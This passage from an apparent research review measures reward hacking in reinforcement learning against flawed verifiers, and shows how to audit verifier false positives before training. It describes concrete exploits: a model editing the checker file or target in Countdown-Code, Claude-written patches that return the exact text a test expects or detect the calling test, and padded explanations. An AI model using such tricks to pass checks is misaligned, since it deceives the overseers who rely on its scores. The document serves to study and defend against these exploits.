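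This is suggestive at best, since it rests on six onsets from one policy model. The rank correlation is −0.83, and a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The first 60 steps also include most of the time before the earliest onset, at step 68, so the ratio for that bias is hardly a forecast.

The researchers repeated two of the settings with smaller and larger bonuses. The "20 percent" column gives the step at which the habit's prevalence reached 20 percent.

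| Dataset and bias | Bonus | Onset | 20 percent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 0.79 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 0.87 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 0.88 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 0.95 |

These figures support the relationship between odds ratio and onset only for a bonus of 0.5, although Wang and colleagues write that it holds for every bonus size. With the other two sizes, the format bias has the higher odds ratio but a much later onset. The same is true at 0.5 if the ratio comes from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60. The odds ratio may still matter, but it evidently can't predict onset reliably by itself.

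The effect of the bonus is also less clear than it appears from the onsets. A larger bonus made the lexical habit spread sooner, reaching 20 percent at step 80 instead of step 139. But the format habit spread at almost the same speed with all three bonuses, even though its recorded onset moved from step 316 to step 262.

The criterion itself could explain this. The gap in reward equals the size of the bonus multiplied by the share of responses that receive it. A gap of 0.08 therefore requires 27 percent of responses to receive the bonus when it is 0.3, but only 8 percent when it is 1.0. If all the runs used the same thresholds, a larger bonus would produce an earlier onset even if the policy behaved identically. Since the speed was nearly constant, something other than the bonus may also have been making the format more common.

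Once hacking began, most of the habits spread quickly, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format bias was again the exception. Wang and colleagues think this is because Qwen3-4B found the format hard to write. When they asked the model to show each habit, it succeeded in 66 percent of attempts for the format and at least 95 percent for the others.

An exploit that began late could still do more damage than one that began early. Self-praise began late on HealthBench, and the model that learned it scored 36.1 on that benchmark, below both the untrained model (42.8) and the model trained without a bias (47.4). The models that learned the tone and lexical biases, which began much earlier, scored 43.2 and 44.4. A low odds ratio would lead us to expect this, because a habit that tends to accompany bad answers does more damage if it spreads.

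### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

A policy may have learned an exploit before it is trained against the verifier. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and can also edit the file that checks it, so it can earn reward by changing the target or by making the checker accept everything.

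The researchers first had OpenAI's o4-mini produce about 16,000 example solutions. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every example that passed the checker, which is a common way to filter training data. Of the 15,599 examples left, about 1.2 percent were hacks.

The researchers took models that had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuned them on these examples, and then trained them again. The paper states that all of them learned to exploit the checker within 100 steps, but its results are more mixed. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

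Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning examples kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that those hacks had caused the model's hacking. They also influenced which exploit it used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker, as in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead.

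This result fits the waiting-time calculation. Khalifa and colleagues used 256 rollouts per step. If a fine-tuned model hacked at the rate hacks appeared in its fine-tuning examples, it would find the flaw immediately and produce about three hacks per step from the start. Over 100 steps, it would receive at least 300 rewards for hacking, similar to the number that preceded the onset of hacking in Lyu and colleagues' study.

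A larger share of hacks in the fine-tuning data led to earlier onset. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on three small models, using 2,000 examples of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. In each model, hacking rose most slowly with the 5 percent share. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80 percent of the time with all three shares, so for that model the share affected only the speed. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number, because the same model's hacking rate stayed below 20 percent in the main experiment, even though its data contained more hacks (about 190, compared with 100 at the 5 percent share).

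A model that knows about an exploit may still not try it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents describing three ways to cheat on programming tasks. The models could then describe these exploits but rarely used them unprompted. During reinforcement learning without hints, both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. A weaker KL penalty made hacking appear sooner.

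### Model families that learn at different speeds

Some models seem slow to learn exploits even with many opportunities. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. The team mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed verifier's reward and a secure verifier's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest programs whose bugs the flawed verifier missed.

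EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent. When not asked, GPT-OSS-20B used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen also learned slowly in reinforcement learning because it is less likely to apply hacking to new problems.

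The evidence for a lasting difference between the families is limited. EleutherAI reported no reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS models were the ones that failed to learn hacking without hints, but Yudelson and Ivanov later found that GPT-OSS-120B reliably learned to hack in diverse programming environments. Qwen3 models also learned quickly in other settings, including Countdown-Code after fine-tuning.

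The design of EleutherAI's environment may partly explain this. It has 26 kinds of exploit, so each flaw appears in only some of the tasks and a policy receives fewer rewards for any one method. The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that such narrow exploits also benefit less from shared parameters.

### Task difficulty and the time to onset

Lyu and colleagues compared runs on hard problems, which the original model solved in one or two of eight attempts, with runs on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, hacking occurred only on the hard problems in seven pairs and never on the easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

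Some exploits on easy problems started with as many as 9.4 rewards per step and still did not spread, so the number of rewards alone can't explain this result. One reason is that each reward on a hard problem had a larger advantage, here about 2.6 times that on an easy one. Another is that an exploit must pass more often than the average response to become more common. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of all responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of those to easy ones, so a phrase that passed half the time would tend to become more common only on the hard problems.

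Easy tasks give less protection if an exploit can add to the reward for a correct answer. In the mathematics runs it could not, because a correct answer already earned full reward. Prime Intellect tested a case where it could, using writing tasks with explicit rules and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When the model earned task reward only for following every rule, which it almost never managed, half the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it earned partial credit and could improve gradually, reaching half took 58 or 77 steps, depending on the number of rules. But when the rules were so easy that the model always earned full task reward, reaching half took 47 to 51 steps. Only the bonus then made some responses score higher than others.

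The order of tasks can also affect when reward hacking begins. Deng and colleagues found that it began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers compete less with exploits the policy has already found.

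## How to measure a verifier's false positives before training

Measuring a verifier's false positives requires a second source of truth, called a reference, because the verifier's own verdicts can't show which of its acceptances were mistakes. The reference can be a larger set of tests, an official solution or an expert.

### Why the training log is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that a training log alone can't show whether a verifier has accepted wrong responses. They compare two imaginary runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in one run, but some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both runs, so every update and every later batch of responses is also the same. A monitor that uses only the log must give the same result for both runs, and that result will be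 wrong for one of them. Logging gradients or response probabilities doesn't help, because those are identical too.

No method that uses only the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses. When the verifier accepts two different answers and only one is correct, making the first answer rarer reduces accepted errors if that answer is wrong but loses correct responses if it is right, and the log is the same in both cases.

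The proofs assume that the monitor knows nothing else about the task, but people usually know more. Anyone who sees a judge accept a lone colon as the solution to an arithmetic problem can tell that the judge is wrong, using knowledge that isn't in the log.

Moya and colleagues also tested how far a limited number of correctness labels could go. They returned to the digit-replacement task, on which ordinary GRPO had removed almost all correct answers. During training, they audited a random share of the accepted responses, meaning that they looked up whether each was really correct, and used the results to adjust the updates. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. The correction moves the parameters against

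v = h − (g · h / |g|²) g

The second term removes the part of h that points along g. A small step against v therefore lowers the rate of accepted errors without changing the overall acceptance rate, so the rate of accepted correct responses rises by the same amount. When a quarter of accepted responses are audited, each error found counts four times in the estimate of h to account for errors in the unaudited responses.

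| Training method | Average audits per run | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all audited | 293 | 97.2% |

Subtracting h itself, without removing anything, worked about as well by the end (96.1 percent with a quarter audited), although correctness rose more slowly.

Seventy-two labels were enough partly because errors were so common. More than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, so almost every batch of audits found some. If one accepted response in 10,000 were wrong, 72 random audits would find no errors more than 99 percent of the time. It also helped that the labels were perfect, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task.

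### Choosing a reference and labelling responses

A useful reference makes fewer mistakes than the verifier, and different ones. For programs, it might be a much larger test suite or a comparison with the official fix. For open-ended answers, it might be a panel of stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a panel to compare possible training judges on the untrained model's responses to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in 4.4 percent of its verdicts and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1 percent, a difference large enough to rule out a judge before training.

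Even a small error rate in the reference can add more false positives to an audit than a good verifier really makes. For example, a verifier might accept all of 500 correct responses and five of 500 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the reference mistakenly marks 2 percent of the correct responses as wrong, the audit counts ten more false positives. The measured rate is then 15 out of 510, or 2.9 percent, nearly three times the real one. There are usually few enough apparent false positives for a person to check each one.

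The responses used to measure false positives should come from the policy that is about to be trained, with the same prompts, sampling temperature, tools and length limit as in training. The length limit matters because some judges accept solutions that are cut off before reaching an answer.

Labelling every response is often too expensive, but if the verifier rarely rejects correct answers, an expert can estimate its false-positive rate by labelling only a sample of the responses it accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and the expert finds that 8 of 100 randomly chosen accepted responses are wrong. This suggests that about 24 of the 300 are wrong. Treating all 700 rejected responses as wrong brings the total to 724, so the false-positive rate is about 24 out of 724, or 3.3 percent. The 95 percent interval for 8 out of 100 runs from about 4 to 15 percent, which puts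 the false-positive rate between roughly 1.7 and 6 percent. If the verifier often rejects correct answers, the expert must also label some of the rejected responses.

### Rates for individual tasks

An average over tasks can conceal very different problems. A false-positive rate of 1 percent across 500 tasks could mean that the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a hundred on every task, or that it accepts every wrong answer on five tasks and none on the rest. Separating these cases takes repeated samples from each task, and the intervals are wide. If a verifier rejects all of n independent wrong responses, the 95 percent upper bound on its false-positive rate is

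1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 31 percent for eight responses and 17 percent for 16. Zhang drew 16 samples per exercise when auditing MBPP before training.

Repeated samples from one task also add less information about the overall rate than samples from different tasks. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By the formula used earlier for correlated tests, eight responses are then worth

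8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. An audit of 300 wrong responses, eight per task, would be worth only about 64. If the verifier rejected them all, the upper bound would be 4.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

The correlation of 0.53 is only a rough guide for false positives, because rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and Xin had human labels for only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 responses. The correlation may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between prompts. Still, an audit meant to estimate the overall rate should draw one or two responses from as many tasks as possible, while an audit meant to find the flawed tasks should draw many from each.

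### What a few hundred samples miss

An audit that finds no false positives among 300 independent wrong responses is evidence that the false positive rate is below about 1 percent. The formula above gives this bound, as does the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of responses. Even a rate below 1 percent may be unsafe, because training draws far more samples than any audit.

If an exploit appears in one of every 10,000 responses, a sample of 300 responses has a 97 percent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of containing no example. A training run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each produces 128,000 responses, and about 13 of them would contain the exploit even if training never made it more common. An auditor would need to sample about 30,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the exploit before training.

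Thirteen rewards would probably have been too few for the exploit to spread in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but might well have been enough at Prime Intellect's higher learning rate. The sample of 300 is too small to distinguish an absent exploit from one that the model will find several times during training.

An auditor who already suspects that a particular short answer fools the verifier can calculate how likely the policy is to give that answer without sampling. Multiplying the probabilities that the policy assigns to each token gives the probability of the whole answer, however small. An auditor could do this for a lone colon on every training prompt.

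Statistical extrapolation can also help with rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a small set is to produce a given behaviour, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast the risk over many more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a similar approach by estimating risks on 30 percent of 7,725 harmful queries and forecasting them for the other 70 percent. Both papers looked for behaviour that was already known, and neither method would reveal an exploit that nobody had thought of. A forecast from the untrained policy also doesn't account for how training changes the policy.

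### Searching for flaws with a fuzzer

Software engineers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray fuzzes verifiers for mathematics answers, short programs and tool calls (structured requests from a model to use other software). The fuzzer starts with a task and its correct answer, then alters the answer in known ways. For example, a mathematics response might give two contradictory answers, a tool call might name the wrong tool or include the same field twice, and a program might return the right values only for the visible tests.

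Each altered response carries a label saying whether it is still correct. The fuzzer sends it to both the verifier under test and a stricter one, and calculates

- the false-positive and false-negative rates;
- how often the two verifiers disagree;
- the share of responses that only the tested verifier accepts, which are candidates for exploits;
- coverage, the share of responses that the verifier can read at all.

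Ray first tested verifiers that contained deliberate bugs. They accepted 83 percent of the wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. The wrong responses were designed to trigger the bugs, so the rates would be much lower for an ordinary policy. The tests were more useful for showing which repairs worked. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics rate from 83 to 23 percent, and comparing numbers more precisely brought it to zero. For programs, ignoring printed text cut the rate from 55 to 26 percent, and adding hidden tests eliminated the remaining false positives.

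Existing open-source checkers show why the false-positive rate needs to be reported alongside coverage.

| Checker | Wrong responses accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 90% |
| SymPy-based answer checker | 0 of 60 | 76% |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | 0% |

The jsonschema result doesn't measure the checker's accuracy, because the checker could not read any of the 80 tool calls. All ten responses that math-verify wrongly accepted mentioned the right value in a sentence without presenting it as the final answer. Whether these are errors depends on how strictly the designers want answers formatted.

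In a further test on mathematics, a search that tried responses from a fixed list found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all 100. These results don't estimate how soon a language model would find an exploit, because the list contained many of them. Fuzzing can show that a flaw exists, but *Before the Model Learns the Bug* did not test whether a trained policy would produce the responses that trigger it.

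### Attacking real programming tasks

A language model can search for flaws that no list of alterations includes. Rajan gave Claude models a bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan did not count a passing patch as an exploit if its changed lines matched the official fix. For each of the other passing patches, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that ran the patched code and the officially fixed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

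The table shows how many of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were at each stage. Three numbers separated by commas come from three repeated runs.

| Attacker | Some patch passed | Behaved differently from the official fix | Differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 | 5, 7, 3 |

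The second check removed three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 seemed to have hacked, because the only passing patches for those tasks were the official fix. An earlier version of the paper counted all 14, which is why Gupta and Joshi cite a rate of 28.5 percent instead of 22.4. Counting correct patches as exploits was a worse problem when Sonnet 5.5 could not see the official fix. Of its 91 passing "exploits", 28 were correct, probably because the shortest way to pass the tests was often to fix the bug, though some may also have been memorised.

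Many of the remaining patches were plainly attempts to cheat the tests. One checked which function had called it and skipped part of the usual processing only for two particular tests. Another returned the exact text a test expected, whatever the input.

The three runs with Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly identical totals but did not flag the same tasks each time. In total, 35 tasks were flagged as hackable in at least one run. A single run therefore gives a fairly stable rate for a given attacker but an incomplete list of tasks to repair. Rajan also attacked 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training set, and found between 2 and 4 of them hackable. The exact count is uncertain because the stored results contained only parts of some patches.

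Rajan measured how often wrong patches pass when a model is simply trying to solve the task, using the successful attempts that other researchers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan excluded patches identical to the official fix and tested 873 others, one per task. Of these, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong and most of the other differing patches to be harmless. With a second reviewer's verdicts, the estimate ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent. In a similar set from R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged 5.4 percent wrong.

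A determined attacker may therefore be able to hack most tasks even if fewer than one in ten accepted patches is wrong. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ and no person labelled the patches. But some of the wrong patches were already exploits, including one that detected the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. A developer who fine-tunes a model on such examples could teach it to hack before reinforcement learning begins, as happened in Countdown-Code.

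### Altering correct outputs

Attackers look for shortcuts, so they can overlook a grader that is merely too tolerant. Rajan tested graders for 40 scientific computing tasks by damaging the correct outputs in simple ways, such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number", which requires no language model. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the best solutions were missing.

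None of the attacks had found these five flaws. But altering correct outputs would not reveal a grader that the policy can overwrite, or a proof checker that a submission can switch off. An attack on another benchmark did find such a proof checker. An audit that uses both attacks and altered outputs covers more kinds of flaw than either method alone.

### Checking that a repair works

A developer who finds an exploit can add a test to block it. The new test must pass on the official fix and fail on the exploit. Rajan found that tests written by a language model often did neither. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests for 11 tasks that a quality score had marked for repair. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on the official fix. Adding such a test to a training environment would replace a false positive with a false negative, or make the task impossible.

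Asking another model to judge the tests did not solve the problem. Eight of the 11 tasks were actually hackable. In the version without an automatic check against the official fix, the judge reported that seven of these eight were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. With the automatic check, the judge reported five and running the tests confirmed two, though a bug had aimed most of the tests in that version at the wrong exploits.

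The method worked much better once every case was decided by running the code. Rajan later found 324 wrong patches in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B and produced a working test for 290 of them. Each test blocks a known wrong patch, so a developer still has to repeat the search to find other wrong patches that pass.

### How the rate changes with the policy

A false positive rate measured on one model's mistakes may be far too low for a better model. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge mentioned earlier, rejected far fewer of the wrong mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The same pattern held for nearly all the other judges and in tests on general knowledge and reasoning.

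Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weaker models more often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion, which is much harder to spot. Harder problems don't easily explain the result, because the comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer. GPT-4o was better than Qwen2.5-7B at catching errors, but its advantage shrank as the models being judged got stronger.

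These were separate models, not one policy at different stages of training, and a verifier with a reference, such as an answer key or test suite, may behave differently from a judge without one. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat rising error rates as a hypothesis for verifiers that use a reference. In the training runs described earlier, the measured share of errors grew for the approximate arithmetic checker and the weak rubric judge, but not for the strong rubric judge or the MBPP tests.

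### What to record at the start and end

Because a verifier's false positive rate can rise or fall during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting uncertainty intervals. They also recommend recording the verifier's exact version and settings, the share of invalid responses, and a trusted score alongside the training reward.

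The underlying counts are more informative than any single rate. In this invented example, an auditor labels 1,000 responses to the same prompts before and after training, and the verifier rejects no correct answers.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong, accepted | 14 | 20 |
| Wrong, rejected | 686 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 20% |
| Hacked share | 4.5% | 2.2% |

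The false-positive rate has risen tenfold while the hacked share has halved. The policy may have learned an exploit, or it may have stopped making the obvious mistakes that the verifier used to catch. The auditor has to read the 20 accepted errors to find out which. The policy has probably learned an exploit if most of them share a property that was rare at the start, such as a particular opening phrase, and probably hasn't if they are unrelated mistakes on difficult problems.

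Detecting smaller changes takes larger samples. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 2 to 4 percent, each of the two measurements needs about 1,100 independent wrong responses, and a policy that has become good at the task may need many thousands of attempts to produce that many. The reference must also stay out of the reward, because once the policy trains against it, agreement between the verifier and the reference may only mean that the policy has learned to satisfy both.

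The deliberate search is worth repeating at the end of training with the trained policy as the attacker, since the policy may have learned tricks that the original attacker did not try. Storing the rollouts and verdicts from every step takes few resources by comparison. If someone discovers a new exploit months later, they can search the stored rollouts for its trigger and find the step at which the policy first earned reward from it.

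## Whether the measurement predicts when hacking begins

A measurement made before training could predict four things: on which tasks the verifier will reward wrong answers, whether those answers will become more common, at which training step the increase will start, and how much true performance will fall as a result. Predicting one of these correctly is only weak evidence that the measurement predicts the others. For example, an audit may correctly identify the tests that accept a certain wrong program, but training may not make the policy write that program more often.

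### Where reward leaked in the MBPP runs

Zhang tested everything except the timing in one experiment on MBPP's short Python exercises. Zhang trained three small models (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B) in two ways that differed only in whether a program earned reward by passing the original MBPP tests or the much larger set of MBPP+ tests. Each model had five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests, all on the same 250 exercises. Zhang registered the main predictions and thresholds before collecting the data.

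Zhang ran the audit before any training, drawing 16 programs per exercise from the model and calculating what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. These failures are best called apparent false positives, because the extended tests are also sometimes wrong.

This simple audit predicted well which exercises would have the most apparent false positives during training. For Qwen, the rank correlation between an exercise's audit score and its share of apparent false positives was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. In the Qwen runs, apparent false positives made up 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on the exercises that the audit had flagged and 2.1 percent on the rest.

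Part of the correlation may come from faults in the extended tests. A test that wrongly rejects correct programs raises both the audit score and the share measured in training, so the two agree even if the original tests are fine. Zhang checked all 2,821 apparent false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed real bugs in 47.57 percent, with an interval of 36 to 61 percent. The share was 68.84 percent under an earlier version of the checking rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extended tests. The figures for DeepSeek and Llama were 45 and 63 percent, although the Llama programs were checked least thoroughly.

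Sixteen samples were also too few to identify every affected exercise. Training produced apparent false positives on 74 exercises that the audit had scored as clean, but these added almost nothing to the total. Repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the total, so a developer with limited time could use the audit to choose which tests to fix first.

### Inflated reward without measurable damage

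With the original tests, 58.8 percent of rollouts received reward, made up of about 50.0 percent that passed both sets of tests and 8.8 percent that were apparent false positives. With the extended tests, 50.4 percent received reward, a difference of 8.37 percentage points.

On 292 other exercises, the Qwen models trained with the extended tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss. But training improved the model by less than 3 points on new MBPP exercises and less than 2 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of that improvement.

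The audit did not reliably predict damage on individual exercises either. On unseen exercises that the audit flagged, the Qwen models trained with the original tests finished 1.60 points behind those trained with the extended tests. The DeepSeek models trained with the original tests finished 1.39 points ahead, and the difference for Llama was inconclusive.

Apparent false positives were present from step 0 and did not become more common, even in new 800-step runs with DeepSeek and Llama. Counting only confirmed bugs did not change the result over 400 steps. The longer DeepSeek runs would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were much less sensitive, with a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

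Two features of the exercises help explain why nothing grew. First, on exercises where every accepted program in the audit was an apparent false positive, such programs already made up about 95 percent of those rewarded in groups with mixed verdicts, so their share had little room to rise. Second, the errors varied. On the exercise with the largest persistent cluster of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single program to reinforce.

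Because hacking did not grow, the experiment can't show whether the audit would have predicted the timing of that growth. The experiment also covered only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short exercises where the models could not read or edit the tests. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 exercises.

Even labelling the errors becomes harder with stronger models. Zhang asked language models to tell wrong accepted programs from correct ones by reading the code, and scored them by how often they rated a random correct program above a random wrong one (guessing would score 50 percent). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 89 percent on errors by the small trained models, but only 62 percent on its own errors. When it and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged each other's programs, all the scores stayed between 59 and 64 percent, so stronger models' mistakes were apparently harder to spot even for a different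 model.

### A setting with an exact reference

Arunkumar and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by using a task that a program can mark exactly. An invented security system allows or blocks an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. The policy sees a decision and explains it by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can try them all and find every smallest set that determines the decision.

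The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to one of these sets, with recall R, the share of a set that the explanation cites:

true reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If three features determine the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the reward is 0.55, ignoring small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

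The researchers then degraded this verifier in seven ways. The sufficiency verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so the explanation with eight features would earn full reward. Each of the other six ignored precision, checked only the stated decision, misread features at random, used outdated rules, merged related features, or had a language model read the explanation.

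Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on prepared explanations to calculate its selection error and signed gap. **Selection error** is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half an error. The **signed gap** is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. They call a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

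Qwen3-4B trained for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true reward on 96 new cases was 0.731 before training. Two values separated by a comma come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Clear improvement |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| No precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
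| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Almost no learning |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Less improvement |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Decline without padding |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Decline without padding |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Merged features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
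| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The first sufficiency run is the one described earlier, in which the verifier's score ended at 0.940. In both sufficiency runs, the policy learned to cite seven or eight features, compared with about four under the exact verifier.

Selection error identified the harmless verifiers well. The verifier with outdated rules scored explanations far too low during training, but this was harmless because it mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO-style training depends on comparisons within a group. The audit also correctly identified the language-model judge as harmless for the same reason. The researchers had informally expected that judge to be hacked because its scores were too high at the start.

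Padding appeared quickly. The gap between the sufficiency verifier's score and the true reward widened from the first steps, and within about 50 steps the policy was citing more features than in any run with another verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues did not forecast the step at which padding would begin, and there was little delay to predict, because the policy already cited five or six features at the start and only had to cite more. Each run had 1,200 rollouts, at eight per step, so an exploit with a frequency of one in 10,000 rollouts would have had only an 11 percent chance of appearing at all.

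### The kind of outcome and the size of the damage

To predict the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rollouts earned different rewards, so that the policy could learn something. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The researchers made this fit after the first runs had finished, so only later runs could test it.

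The difference in β is easy to misread as a difference in total damage. In the first set of runs, optimistic verifiers with a selection error of about 0.2 reduced true reward by 0.18 to 0.23, and a pessimistic verifier with almost the same selection error reduced it by 0.19 and 0.22 in its two runs. The optimistic verifiers did this damage in about half to two-thirds as many useful steps, partly because u falls as padding spreads, since eventually every rollout earns full reward. Because u depends on how far hacking has gone, it is a poor basis for a forecast unless it comes from a short pilot run, as the researchers suggest.

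They repeated the experiment with new software, two model families and several training configurations. The table compares the formula's predictions with the damage in the first configuration.

| Verifier | Predicted damage | Observed damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Decision only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Merged features | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Outdated rules | 0.051 | −0.004 |

These predictions use values of β that the researchers revised after registering the forecasts. The original values would have missed by more.

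The kinds of outcome largely replicated. The sufficiency verifier caused padding in every configuration, and its damage was positive in all ten comparisons, although only seven were statistically clear. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Registered tests of adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. The effect of optimism was more visible than in the original runs. In one configuration, the sufficiency verifier's damage was 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while the damage from the verifier that misread 15 percent of features was 0.018 and 0.012.

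The researchers also suggest that a policy needs a certain competence before padding does much harm. When they gave the small model Phi-3.5-mini more initial fine-tuning, the damage rose from 0.017 ± 0.039 to 0.087 ± 0.031. With uncertainties this large, the comparison is only suggestive.

Selection error may seem very different from the rates described earlier, but for a pass/fail verifier it is Youden's index in another form. Suppose the verifier compares one correct and one wrong answer, with false-positive rate f and false-negative rate n. It prefers the wrong answer with probability fn, and ties count half, so

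selection error = fn + ½[f(1 − n) + (1 − f)n] = (f + n)/2 = (1 − J)/2

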